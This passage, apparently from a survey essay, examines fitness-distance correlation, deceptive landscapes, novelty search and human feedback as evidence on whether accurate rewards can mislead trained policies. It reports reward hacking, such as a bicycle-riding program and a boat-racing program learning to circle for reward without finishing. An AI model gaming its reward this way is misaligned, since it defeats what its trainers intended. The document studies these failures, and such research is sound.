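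Jones and Forrest also reported that FDC was consistent with the surprising results on the Tanese functions. When each term covers eight positions and distance is measured from any one best string, *r* is zero, which fits the genetic algorithm's failure on 32 bits. However, *r* measured this way is also zero on the 128-bit version, where the algorithm nearly always succeeded. FDC also does not reflect problem size. Ten four-bit traps joined end to end have exactly the same *r* as one, although a single trap is easy.

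### A score that crossover can climb

FDC's success was surprising because it measures distance by counting differing bits, which ignores how a genetic algorithm moves. Jones called this "encouraging and alarming". Altenberg (1997), in *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis*, suspected that the success depended on the choice of test problems, and designed a score to make FDC fail.

The score depends on switches, the places in a string where neighbouring bits differ. The string 00001111 has one switch, and 01010101 has seven. The best string is all ones. For a string of *n* bits with *d* zeros and *k* switches, the score is

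*f* = max(0, 1 − *k* / *K*), where *K* = 2*d*(*n* − *d*)/*n*.

*K* is the average number of switches among strings with that many zeros, so a string scores well if it has fewer switches than is usual for its distance from the best string. All ones scores 1, and Altenberg set the all-zero string slightly lower so that only one string would have the top score. With eight bits, 00001111 scores 0.75 and 01010101 scores 0. Strings with a single zero are much closer to the best string but score lower than 00001111. 11111110 scores 0.43, and a string with its only zero in the middle scores 0.

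Exchanging all the ones and zeros in a string doesn't change its switches, but it changes its distance from the best string from *d* to *n* − *d*. Every near string therefore has a far one with the same score, apart from the small adjustment to all zeros, so *r* is almost exactly zero. Altenberg also made a scatter plot of 40,000 random 64-bit strings and found no structure that could guide a search towards the best one. The next-best strings are half ones and half zeros, which puts them 32 bits from the best. By Jones and Forrest's reading, a genetic algorithm should do about as badly as random guessing.

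Crossover nevertheless finds the best string. If the program cuts 00001111 and 11110000 in the middle and swaps their second halves, it gets 00000000 and 11111111. Selection favours strings with long runs of equal bits, and crossover joins these into longer runs. Altenberg ran an algorithm with crossover and no mutation 200 times at each string length.

| Bits | Population | Successful runs | Mean evaluations when successful | Share of all strings tried |
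|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2,000 | 100% | 56,300 | 1 in 300 |
| 32 | 3,000 | 93% | 164,000 | 1 in 26,000 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 41% | about 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion |

The prediction under test was that the algorithm would do no better than random guessing. The algorithm found the best string in 41% of runs, which clearly refutes this. Altenberg set a limit of two million guesses for 50 bits, and that many random guesses would find the best string about twice in a billion attempts. The problem still might not count as easy, since 59% of runs failed. In those runs, every string in the population came to have the same bit at some position, and without mutation they could not recover.

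### Taking distance from the search operator

Jones had suggested defining distance by the moves the search uses. Altenberg tried two such distances. The simpler is the number of switches, which is the fewest crossovers that could turn a string and its complement into all ones and all zeros. With this distance the correlation is clearly negative, which was almost inevitable because Altenberg had built the score from switches.

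The other distance, based on crossover, is better evidence. Altenberg started from the best string and its complement and ran crossover backwards. Strings that one crossover could produce got a distance of 1, those produced by mating these at random got 2, and so on for 398 generations. Scores fell steadily over roughly the first hundred generations and then levelled off. The procedure works because single-point crossover is reversible. If it can turn one pair of strings into another, it can turn them back with the same probability. The procedure would be useless for crossover that picks each bit from either parent, because the string of all ones is then one step from any pair of complementary strings.

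Altenberg also ran the algorithm with mutation and no crossover. It never found the best string. In nearly all runs at 24 and 32 bits, and in 82.5% at 40 bits, it settled on a string that was half zeros and half ones. Measuring distance in mutations shows why. Among 64-bit strings, those one mutation away from the best string score at most 0.49, those two away reach 0.74, and those three away reach 0.83. A population that already scores 0.9 would have to pass through these lower scores to reach the best string. The same scores are therefore fairly easy to search with one operator and close to impossible with another. No single value of *r* can reflect this difference unless the distance measure changes with the operator.

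Altenberg's alternative to distance was evolvability, the chance that an operator produces offspring with better scores than their parents, recorded during the runs for each level of parental score. As scores rose, this chance soon vanished under random guessing but stayed high under crossover and mutation, which correctly suggested that both operators would reach high scores. Mutation had no chance of getting from the half-and-half strings to all ones, but this became clear only on closer inspection of the highest scores, where mutation had at first looked even better than crossover.

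Altenberg acknowledged that evolvability has other weaknesses. It doesn't account for the size of each improvement. In some problems every step is an improvement, but the path is so long that the search takes impractically long. Measuring evolvability also requires high-scoring strings, which must be found first, so it takes as much computation as running the search.

A further problem with partial feedback is that evolvability does not take the goal into account. Under a misplaced optimum, a learner could keep improving its score until it reached the wrong behaviour, and its evolvability would look excellent throughout. Evolvability can help forecast whether the score will keep rising, but not whether the behaviour will get closer to what the trainers want.

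### A path too narrow to affect the average

Altenberg's example concerned FDC values near zero and left open whether strongly positive or negative values could be wrong. In *Fitness distance correlation and Ridge functions*, Quick, Rayward-Smith and Smith (1998) found a class of functions that FDC rates as highly misleading, although a genetic algorithm and a simple hill climber both solved every one tested.

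*On Classifications of Fitness Functions* (Jansen, 1999) gives a compact example. A string of *n* bits normally scores *n* minus its number of ones, but strings whose ones all come first, such as 0000, 1000, 1100, 1110 and 1111, score *n* + 1 plus their number of ones. Across most of the landscape, scores therefore rise towards all zeros. From there, a ridge of increasing scores leads to all ones, the best string, by changing zeros to ones one at a time from the left. A hill climber reaches all zeros, or meets the ridge on the way, and then follows the ridge to the top. Each point on the ridge below the top has only one neighbour with a higher score, so the whole climb takes on the order of *n*² evaluations.

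With ten bits, 11 of the 1,024 strings are on the ridge. FDC weights all strings equally, so the 1,013 off the ridge bring *r* to about +0.74. At twenty bits, *r* is above 0.99. Jansen calls the correlation very small, but the formula gives these high values, which agree with Quick and colleagues' description of the functions as highly misleading.

The scatter plot doesn't solve the measure's problem here, because it shows how far each string is from the best one but not which strings are neighbours. Replacing each string on the ten-bit ridge with any other that has the same number of ones leaves the plot unchanged. There are about 3 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose such strings, but only about one in nine billion produces a connected path of one-bit steps. Quick and colleagues accordingly found that most functions with the same plot as a ridge function are not easy to optimise.

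A search can therefore succeed despite a strongly positive *r*, or fail despite a negative one. In the customer-service example with three habits, the search ended at the standard reply even though *r* over all eight combinations is −0.31. The correlation is negative because full service, which the search never reaches, scores so much higher than anything else.

### Samples, ties and the limits of any measure

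Computing FDC exactly requires scoring every solution, and the number of bit strings doubles with each added bit. In practice, researchers compute it from a sample, and the result can depend heavily on which solutions the sample contains. A million random 64-bit strings have about a 1-in-18-trillion chance of including any particular string. *A comparison of predictive measures of problem difficulty in evolutionary algorithms* (2000) gives experimental evidence that values from random samples "can be completely unreliable", with no relation to how fast a genetic algorithm converges or how good its final result is. It also reports that it is easy to find functions for which all the measures it studied give misleading results, even among functions that a steepest-ascent climber can solve.

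Ties weaken the measure too. *Deceptiveness and Neutrality* (2009) generated landscapes with more and more neighbours of equal score and found that *r* moved towards zero. Pass/fail feedback is an extreme case. Replacing a score that counts ones with a test that only the all-ones string passes changes *r* from −1 to −0.52 for four bits, −0.10 for ten and −0.004 for twenty. The test is accurate and its best solution is the right one, but it provides almost no guidance towards that solution.

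Some of these problems would affect any measure of difficulty. Jansen points out that a constant function and a function with one hidden peak look identical until someone samples the peak, yet the first is trivial to optimise and the second may take impractically long. Even for plain local search, working out which local optimum a given starting point leads to can be extremely hard. In 2007, *A note on problem difficulty measures in black box optimization* generalised this kind of argument. It defined difficulty measures rigorously and proved that, if certain assumptions of complexity theory hold, no measure, exact or approximate, can in general both predict difficulty and run in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

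The result covers all possible scoring functions, including ones nobody would use. A measure could still work on a restricted class of problems, and Jansen argues that anyone proposing one should say which class it is for. FDC never came with such a statement, so researchers could keep finding counterexamples without settling where it is safe to use.

### Landscape analysis since then

Later researchers mostly responded by measuring more things. Exploratory landscape analysis computes many easily computed statistics, or features, from a sample, such as curvature and the distribution of scores, and trains a machine-learning model to choose a suitable search algorithm from them. One software library offers more than 300 such features. Ombaso, Bosman and colleagues (2026) object in *A Flexible and Generic Approach for Explainable Landscape Analysis* that this approach often predicts performance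 without explaining it, and in their own toolbox they return to a small set of features that a person can interpret. One of these, dispersion, measures how close together the best solutions found are. Solutions that lie far apart suggest several separate regions of attraction, which a single correlation with distance can hide.

The toolbox keeps FDC but makes two changes. It measures distance from the best solution in the sample, since users rarely know the true optimum, and it correlates ranks instead of raw values. Using ranks can change the result considerably. If the score of 1111 in the four-bit trap rises from 4 to 10 and then to 20, the original *r* goes from +0.34 to −0.16 and then to −0.35. This changes the problem's classification from misleading to straightforward, even though a one-bit search goes wrong just as often as before. The rank correlation stays at +0.62 because 1111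 ranks first in all three cases.

Using the best solution in the sample as the goal is risky, as Ombaso and colleagues' own example shows. They trained a neural network with nine parameters to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Along the training path, error and distance from the best point were almost perfectly correlated. Among 1,000 random settings of the same network, the correlation was 0.09. They take the first result to mean that training did not get stuck. But a path along which the error falls steadily will tend to show such a correlation even if it leads to an unintended behaviour, because its last point is also its best.

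FDC is also used in other fields. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) uses it to describe biological landscapes, where a value near +1 means that selection for immediate gains would lead a population away from the best genotype. *Accuracy Can Lie* (2025) uses it to estimate how much guidance a landscape of software settings gives an automatic tuner. The usual interpretations of landscape measures do not always hold in a new field. In automatic test generation, *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) compared landscape measures with success rates on 7,029 branches of code and found that rugged landscapes, which researchers usually expect to be hard, were easier. Flat stretches may partly explain this, because they make neighbouring scores similar without giving the search any direction.

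### What FDC for a feedback signal would require

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have computed FDC for a feedback signal used in training or for a trained policy. The closest is probably *Permutation-based Reasoning and Intelligence Search Method (PRISM)* (Mambwe, 2026), which applies FDC to the order of instructions in a prompt. Mambwe wrote six instructions for solving a mathematics problem, such as "plan", "compute" and "answer", and tried all 720 orders with the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on the same 32 questions. Accuracy ranged from 6.3% to 96.9%. In the three worst orders, "answer" came before "compute".

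In a search over 720 orders, fitness-distance correlation (FDC) was −0.346, which should mean that scores guide the search well, yet evolutionary search gained no clear advantage. Because 60 of the orders tied for first place, random sampling needed only 10.8 evaluations on average to find a best one, compared with 9.9 for evolutionary search. Mambwe had more success in predicting failure. Across 5,040 orders of neural-network modules, FDC was −0.063 and an order's score was almost no help in predicting the score one move away. Evolutionary search succeeded in 19 of 40 runs there, and random sampling in 30. Both experiments searched over arrangements of fixed parts rather than training a model on a reward, so neither tested whether FDC can warn that feedback will lead a learner astray.

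To test that, researchers would first need examples of the intended behaviour. *Fitness landscape of the cellular automata majority problem* repeats the usual complaint about FDC, that it cannot predict anything because it requires knowledge of the optima. Trainers are in a better position than most searchers, since they can often demonstrate what they want on a few tasks even if they can't define it in general. They must not use the behaviour with the highest reward as the goal instead. Suppose that in the customer-service example with four habits, the plain reply earns 5 points instead of 3, which puts it above full service. The problem looks straightforward when distance is measured from the plain reply, because *r* is −0.46, but *r* is +0.46 when distance is measured from full service. The first figure correctly indicates that the reward leads to its own maximum, but the trainers need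 the second because full service is the behaviour they want.

A few examples may not be enough, because many tasks have good answers that look nothing alike. A correct program unlike any of the examples would count as far from the goal, and its high reward would make sound feedback appear misleading. Trainers with good examples can also use a simpler test by estimating the selection error, the chance that the signal scores the worse of two behaviours higher.

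The researchers would also need a sample of alternatives, which they could take from the policy at the start of training. Random sequences of words would be useless, since nearly all of them are nonsense that no policy would write. But a starting policy may never produce the intended behaviour, and its absence from the sample can reverse the sign of the correlation. In the customer-service example with three habits, *r* changes from −0.31 to +0.78 if the sample leaves out full service. The positive value is the better forecast for a program that changes one habit at a time from the account lookup, but the wrong one for a program that had been shown full service once and could build on it. Since the mix of behaviour changes during training, researchers would have to keep taking new samples.

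The hardest requirement to meet is a distance that reflects how training moves from one answer to another. A count of changed characters doesn't reflect this. *SAGE* (2026), a method for improving prompts, uses an embedding model to convert each prompt into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are near each other, and measures the distance between those lists. This is practical, but two answers with similar meanings may be far apart in training if the policy rarely writes one of them. SAGE also uses its distances to measure how similar the scores of nearby prompts are, which doesn't show whether better prompts lie closer to a goal.

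One can also examine the policy's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) mapped how reward varies with these numbers in simulated control tasks, such as moving a humanoid figure. The algorithms it studied optimize a stand-in for the true reward, and parameter changes that raised the stand-in often lowered the true reward. A similar map could show whether raising the training reward makes intended answers more likely, though it would cover very few of the ways a large model's parameters can change.

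Altenberg's backwards procedure does not work for training because it relied on crossover being reversible. Training is not reversible, as the coding example shows, where the policy gets stuck on flawed answers. A closer equivalent would be to reward one sampled answer at a time, make a small update, and record whether the intended examples become more or less probable. That would capture how training moves from the current policy, but it would have to be repeated as the policy changed, and would take nearly as much computation as the training run it was meant to predict.

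## Whether deception carries over to trained policies

The last two sections dealt mostly with short strings of bits and fixed scores. There is an argument that true scores can lead a trained policy astray in the same way:

1. The learner moves by small improvements on behaviours it samples.
2. The behaviours between its present policy and the intended one score lower than the present policy does.
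3. The feedback reports those lower scores truthfully.
4. No other route to the intended policy is open.

If all four premises hold, it follows almost automatically that learning settles on behaviour other than what was intended, because together the premises describe a misleading path. The dispute is over how often they all hold at once. Simulated robots provide the best evidence that they sometimes do, while the best reasons for doubt come from language models.

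### Robots that head for the exit

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through two mazes. The robot senses how far away the walls are in six directions and roughly where the exit lies. Its score is a constant minus its distance from the exit when time runs out. The score accurately measures how close the robot finished to the exit, but not whether the path from there is open. Both mazes have dead ends close to the exit, and in the harder one the search has to go through robots with much lower scores before it finds one that reaches the exit.

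For comparison, Lehman and Stanley ran the same algorithm with a different reward, which they call novelty search. It ignores the exit and rewards a robot for finishing where few others have finished. If μ₁ to μₖ are the *k* nearest final positions among the current robots and an archive of earlier unusual ones, the novelty of a robot that finishes at *x* is

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ).

In a third version, chance decided which networks reproduced. Each version had 40 runs per maze and up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

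| Basis for selection | Easier maze solved | Harder maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 40 | 3 |
| Novelty of final position | 40 | 39 |
| Chance | 21 | 4 |

In the easier maze, rewarding closeness always worked but took about three times as many evaluations as rewarding novelty. In the harder maze, rewarding closeness succeeded 3 times, although a later passage in the paper gives the number as 4.

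The 39 successes matter for the fourth premise because they show that the same mutations, from the same kind of starting population, could produce networks that solve the harder maze, so the reward must have kept the search from finding them. Woolley and Stanley (2014), in *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration*, tested this by rewarding progress along the correct route, measured with invisible waypoints. Rewarding closeness to the exit solved the harder maze in 4 of 30 runs. The waypoint version needed 26,954 evaluations on average, slightly fewer than novelty search. A better reward was therefore enough to remove the trap, but Woolley and Stanley had to know the route to write it.

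Mazes with dead ends are an obvious place to find misleading paths, but Lehman and Stanley also tested a two-legged walking robot, scored by the distance it covered in 15 seconds. Walking requires rhythmic leg movements, but a robot that is just starting to swing its legs usually falls over and scores badly. Over 50 runs, robots selected for distance averaged 2.88 metres and those selected for novelty averaged 4.04 metres. More than 40% of the distance runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps. The gap between the two methods is much smaller than in the maze, which suggests that distance was still somewhat useful as a guide here, though a poor one.

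These robots came from populations of networks that grow by mutation. Evolution strategies are closer to how trainers usually adjust a policy. They try many small random changes to a single policy's parameters and shift the parameters towards the changes that brought more reward, which approximates following the gradient of the reward. In *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization*, Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2019) built two tasks, one for a point on a plane and one for a four-legged robot with 113 inputs. Each task had a barrier between the learner and its goal, and a penalty at every step for distance from the goal. They compared several methods over five random seeds. Only their own method, which adds a reward for behaving differently from recent policies, reached the goal in both tasks.

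The result for the point is the more useful of the two, because plain evolution strategies did not even learn to walk forward on the four-legged robot. Pacchiano and colleagues attribute this to the barrier, but a robot misled into a barrier would at least have walked up to it, so the signal may have been too weak to learn from. They also designed both tasks to be deceptive, so the experiments show that a misleading path can stop this kind of learner, but not how often trainers would encounter one by accident.

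### When resemblance is the reward

A trainer with a good example of the intended behaviour might reward a learner for resembling it. *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) tests this approach using Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures. Each picture comes from a small network that computes the brightness of every point from its coordinates. A visitor picks the pictures they like, the program mutates the networks behind them, and other visitors can continue from the result. For each of six pictures that people had bred, Woolley and Stanley ran the same algorithm again, but scored new pictures by their similarity to the finished one. They used 150 pictures per generation instead of 15, and allowed 30,000 generations.

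| Picture | Generations when people bred it | Runs that re-created it, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

The ancestors of the Skull include pictures that look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. A search that scored pictures by their similarity to the Skull would discard these ancestors, and Woolley and Stanley argue that a better similarity measure would discard them more reliably. Even when the search succeeded in re-creating the Crescent, the resulting networks averaged 26 connections, compared with 7 in the original, because the search had built the picture piece by piece.

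This is good evidence for the second premise, since the known routes to these pictures pass through others that score badly. It is weaker evidence that searching without a target works better. The visitors weren't trying to make a skull, and nobody would have noticed if they had made something else. Finding *some* appealing picture is far easier than finding a particular one, and Woolley and Stanley say that re-breeding the Skull from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person. It is fair to conclude that resemblance to a finished example can accurately measure progress in appearance and still be a poor guide for the search.

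### Where novelty search gets lost

Rewarding novelty can't mislead a learner about the goal, because the reward ignores the goal, but it depends on there being few ways to be novel. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the harder maze, robots could be novel by wandering into the empty space outside, without learning anything about getting through the maze. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Rewarding closeness to the goal did no better, solving it in 2. The space of possible texts is also unbounded, so a language model rewarded only for novelty could go on producing new kinds of nonsense indefinitely.

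Someone also has to decide which differences count. In the enclosed maze, describing each robot by its final position worked well. When Lehman and Stanley used only its distance from the exit, so that robots in opposite corners could count as the same, successes fell from 39 to 11. Adding detail to the description did no harm there, even when it included 200 positions along the robot's path. But in Pacchiano and colleagues' point task, listing every state along the way failed, although a description based on the final position worked.

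Novelty search still needs a test for success, so that the search stops when a robot reaches the exit. Such a test is easy in a maze, but trainers lack one when the optimum is misplaced.

### What human judgement adds

People can often see that a low-scoring behaviour is promising, and their judgements can add information that the score leaves out. In the 2014 maze experiment, Woolley and Stanley recruited six people who knew evolutionary algorithms. Participants looked at a dozen robots' paths on a screen, picked the promising ones, and chose whether to breed them normally, run a short novelty search from them, or optimise them for closeness to the exit. They solved the harder maze in 7,481 evaluations on average, compared with 33,320 for novelty search alone. A second group without the novelty option needed 24,447 evaluations and about 1,180 choices per solution, compared with 32 choices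 for people who had it.

These people could see the whole maze, so they knew the way out. The task still wasn't easy, as the second group's figures show, because a robot further along the right corridor is not always the better one to breed from. A looping path can be a sign that the robot's network will be hard to improve. People who used the novelty option mostly did so early and left optimisation until the end, once a robot had found the way and the closeness score was no longer misleading.

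Asking a person about every candidate takes too long, so Hornby and Bongard (2012) trained a model of the user's preferences and used it to direct the search, much as RLHF uses a reward model. *Rapid Human-Computer Interactive Conceptual Design of Mobile and Manipulative Robot Systems* (Hornby and Bongard, 2015) describes a later project by the same pair that combined such a model with an ordinary score. One of its robots was meant to swing along beneath a row of rungs, but some versions climbed up between the rungs and walked across the top. A user could correct this by repeatedly preferring a robot that stayed below, even if it fell off earlier. They could also change the task by laying planks just above the rungs.

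The same project measured how much preferences help when they conflict. A four-legged robot had to get around a barrier to reach a target. One kind of simulated user always preferred whichever robot was further right halfway through the run, and another kind preferred the one further left. Each user compared two robots every minute, and each run lasted half an hour.

| Users | Runs that got round the barrier, out of 300 |
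|---|---|
| One, preferring right | 53 |
| Two, both preferring right | 86 |
| Two, preferring opposite sides | 25 |

The robot could get past the barrier on either side, so both kinds of user were giving useful advice. Combining their advice cut the success rate to less than half of what one user achieved alone. Extra computation doesn't explain this, since pairs of users who agreed slowed the program down almost as much. A more likely cause is how the program merged the preferences. It was supposed to model users separately when they disagreed, but in 53% of generations it used a single model fitted to both, which can pull the robot equally towards both ends of the barrier and so fail to guide it around either.

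Simulated users also never tire or change their minds, so the experiment is better evidence about how to combine judgements than about how well people would do. It does not support the idea that more correct feedback always helps.

### Do language models face the same valleys?

One objection to the argument for transfer is that a large network has too many parameters to get stuck, but adding parameters doesn't guarantee a way around an obstacle. If each of 1,000 directions independently had a 1% chance of increasing the reward, the chance that none did would be about 1 in 23,000. The directions aren't independent, though, because the reward depends on the parameters only through what the policy does. A wall in a maze blocks the robot however many connections its network has. In Lehman and Stanley's walking experiments, the networks selected for distance averaged about 273 connections and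 those selected for novelty about 88, yet the larger networks walked less far. These networks are too small to establish whether the same is true of models with billions of parameters.

A more serious objection is that a language model does not have to cross a valley one mutation at a time. It samples whole answers, and if one of them shows the intended behaviour, training can reinforce it directly. In the example of the customer-service program with three habits, full service scores 0.9, the standard reply 0.5, the account lookup alone 0.4 and everything else 0.2. Suppose the program looks up the account in 90% of its replies, asks a follow-up question in 10% and tailors the reply in 10%.

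If the policy decides on each habit independently, replies with a lookup average 0.369 and those without average 0.443. For both follow-up questions and tailoring, the averages are 0.263 with the habit and 0.389 without. Training on exact gradients makes all three habits rarer and rarer until only the standard reply is left. The averages are accurate, but they depend on the current mix of replies, just as schema averages in a genetic algorithm depend on the current population.

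Suppose the program instead has a separate probability for each of the eight combinations and starts from the same mix, in which full service makes up 0.9% of replies. Each percentage point moved from "lookup only" to full service raises the expected reward by 0.01 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.005. The valley disappears because the policy can mix the two behaviours without passing through the half-finished ones between them. Adding the usual penalty for drift from the starting policy creates no new traps. With penalty strength β, the single best policy gives each combination a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). As β falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and then 0.05, the share of full service in that policy rises from 11% to 58% and then 99%.

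Language models fall between these two programs. They write one word at a time and can base each on the earlier ones, so a model can learn to tailor its reply only in cases where it has already looked up the account. But all its answers share the same parameters, so an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others. For short answers that the model already gives occasionally, the first two premises are probably false most of the time.

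Deception becomes more plausible as tasks get longer. If the intended behaviour needs twenty habits together and the policy shows each of them independently in 10% of its attempts, the full combination appears about once in 10²⁰ attempts. In practice, training can then only compare incomplete versions, as the maze search did. If those versions score worse than a simple shortcut, training will favour the shortcut.

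Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of mostly human text, is another reason to doubt that deception carries over, because it may leave the model close to the intended policy. The starting mix can matter more than the scores. As in the four-bit trap, all three habits would spread if the program with independent habits began with each of them at 60%. *EvoRobogami* (2022) tested something similar in robot design by replacing part of a random starting population with designs made by people. The human designs helped most on problems where intuition is a good guide, and a mixture of human and random designs did best. Human examples are therefore a good start, but probably not for tasks that people also get wrong, and starting only from them leaves out alternatives that might be useful.

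Evidence from language models is mixed. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after training on automatically checked answers. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the starting models solved more with many attempts. This fits the view that the starting policy already contains the right answers, and that training concentrates on some of them and loses others. *ProRL* (2025) trained for longer, with measures to keep the model's answers varied, and reported solutions to problems that the starting model failed to solve regardless of the number of attempts. Neither paper looked for a valley of lower reward, so neither tests the second premise directly, but they show that the variety of answers a model keeps during training affects the result.

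### Misleading slopes and flat regions

A learner can fail to reach the intended behaviour without having been misled. On a flat region of the landscape, the scores barely differ, so training has almost nothing to follow. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this can happen even with a reward model that ranks every answer correctly. Training speed depends on the reward variance, meaning how widely the scores vary across the answers the current policy gives. When the variance is low, training is slow, and a less accurate reward model with more varied scores can train the policy faster.

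The reason is easy to see for a policy with one adjustable number per answer, as in the coding example. The number for answer *i* changes at the rate *p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*), where *p*ᵢ is the answer's probability, *r*ᵢ its reward and *r̄* the average reward. Squaring these rates and adding them up gives

Σ *p*ᵢ²(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)² ≤ Σ *p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)²,

because no probability exceeds 1. The right-hand side is the reward variance, so the gradient can never be longer than the standard deviation of the rewards.

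Suppose a policy gives a good, a fair and a bad answer equally often. One reward model scores them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, in the right order. Another scores them 1, 0 and 0.5, wrongly putting the bad answer above the fair one. The first pushes the good answer up at a rate of 0.0033 and the second at 0.167, fifty times as fast. The variance of the scores also depends on the policy, so a reward model that separates one language model's answers well may give nearly equal scores to another's.

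Group relative policy optimisation removes part of this problem, because dividing by each group's standard deviation gives the good answer the same weight under both reward models. The model still learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward. If it solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, about 92% of groups of eight contain no success.

Counting failures doesn't distinguish flat regions from misleading slopes. In Lehman and Stanley's harder maze, rewarding closeness did about as well as chance, but the robots' final positions cluster around the dead ends, so the score was steering them to the wrong places. During training, the reward is a better sign than the number of failures. It hardly moves on a flat region, whereas in the example with independent habits it climbs from 0.376 to 0.5 while full service disappears. Sampling more answers would help a learner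 on a flat region by turning up the occasional success, but it would only give the program in that example more precise estimates of the averages that mislead it.

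## Feedback that is right about each step but rewards going in circles

Trainers often try to help a learner across a flat region by rewarding steps toward the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, taught a program to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, recount that the program was rewarded for getting closer to the goal rather than for reaching it, and that it learned to ride in circles without arriving. Part of every lap brings the bicycle closer to the goal, so the reward for that part was accurate. But the rest of the lap takes the bicycle the same distance away, so the program can only have gained reward over a full lap if any penalty for riding away was smaller than the reward for riding closer.

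OpenAI trained a boat-racing program that had the same problem. It earned points for hitting targets along the course and learned to circle through the same targets instead of finishing. OpenAI's 2016 post on *faulty reward functions* suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented this. Experiments on how people give feedback suggest otherwise, because people tend to reward circling too.

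### Training a dog to follow a path

Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), asked people to train animated dogs in a three-by-three yard of tiles. The dog starts at the bottom left, and the house is at the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, so the correct walk takes four steps. The other four tiles are garden, which the dog should avoid.

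In the first experiment, 39 people each watched 24 dogs make one move each, covering every possible move. They responded on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding at −0.5 and praise at +0.5. Ho and colleagues then added up each person's responses to the six moves of one loop: up, up, right, down into the garden, down again, and left to the starting tile. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people and averaged +1.20. When asked, 92% said a dog would rather get two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all, so people weren't assuming that dogs ignore the future.

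Most people gave feedback in one of two ways. Seventeen praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another seventeen praised any step onto a path tile, even one that took the dog away from the house. Only one person's feedback would have suited a learner that tries to collect as much reward as possible.

The second experiment tested whether people's feedback on the loop would still add up to a positive total once the dog had learned the task. Each of 37 people trained one dog for eight game days, and the dog made the same moves for everyone. It improved over the first five days, walked perfectly on the sixth and seventh, and followed the six-step loop on the eighth. Of the 37 people, 24 still gave the loop a positive total, and the average was +0.67. People continued to praise correct steps, though less as the dog improved.

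### What the praise is worth

Whether this feedback works depends on how the learner interprets it. Ho and colleagues compare two learners. One treats feedback as a comment on the action, so praise means "that was the right move here". It learns the praised move for each tile and walks to the house. The other treats feedback as reward and looks for the behaviour with the largest total reward. It usually discounts future rewards, multiplying a reward that comes *t* steps later by γ*ᵗ*, where γ is below 1.

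Suppose each praise is worth 0.5 and each scolding −0.5. The loop contains four praised moves, because people also praise the dog for leaving the garden, and two scolded ones. One lap is therefore worth

0.5 × (1 + γ + γ² − γ³ − γ⁴ + γ⁵),

and repeating it forever is worth that amount divided by 1 − γ⁶. At γ = 0.95, a lap is worth 0.977 and endless laps 3.69. Walking to the house is worth 0.5 × (1 + γ + γ² + γ³), or 1.85. A shorter loop pays even better. The dog goes up one tile and then repeats up, right, down and left, which earns three praises for each scolding.

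| γ | Walk to the house | Six-step loop | Four-step loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.85 | 3.69 | 5.38 |
| 0.9 | 1.72 | 2.04 | 2.88 |
| 0.8 | 1.48 | 1.25 | 1.63 |
| 0.7 | 1.27 | 1.01 | 1.22 |

Each judgement is right about its own move, but none accounts for how much a correct step matters compared with finishing. Adding the judgements up sets that relative value by default, and it makes looping earn more than finishing. Larger rewards and punishments within the scale wouldn't fix this. At γ = 0.95, the final step would have to earn more than 4.6 points to beat the four-step loop, but the scale stops at 1. The strongest shock for entering the garden isn't enough either, because the three praises in each lap add up to 1.5. The teacher has to praise the intermediate steps less instead.

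People who praise every step onto the path make the problem worse, because a dog can then pace back and forth and earn 0.5 per step forever, a discounted total of 10 at γ = 0.95.

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, who studied how software can learn from human reward, called these loops positive circuits. They traced the problem to people's tendency to give more positive feedback than negative. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had found this tendency among 18 people who trained a simulated robot to bake a cake. On average, 69.8% of a person's rewards were positive, and most people gave more positive rewards than negative ones even in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly.

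Knox and Stone recommended heavy discounting for tasks that end at a goal. In the table, the learner with γ = 0.7 walks to the house. But a short-sighted learner can't learn that an unpraised step will lead to reward later, so the teacher has to judge nearly every step. Knox and Stone also found that restarting the task whenever the learner reaches the goal often helps. If entering the house puts the dog back at the start, the correct walk earns 0.5 on every step, for a total of 10 at γ = 0.95, which is more than either loop earns. But if the teacher praises every step onto the path, the correct walk only ties with pacing.

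### Teachers who see the learner circling

The people in the 2015 experiments never saw their own feedback produce a loop, and a teacher who did might change that feedback. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), tested this with programs that learned from each person's feedback as it arrived. They ran three versions of the experiment with 180 people each. Each person spent ten game days training either a reward-maximising program or one that treated feedback as a comment.

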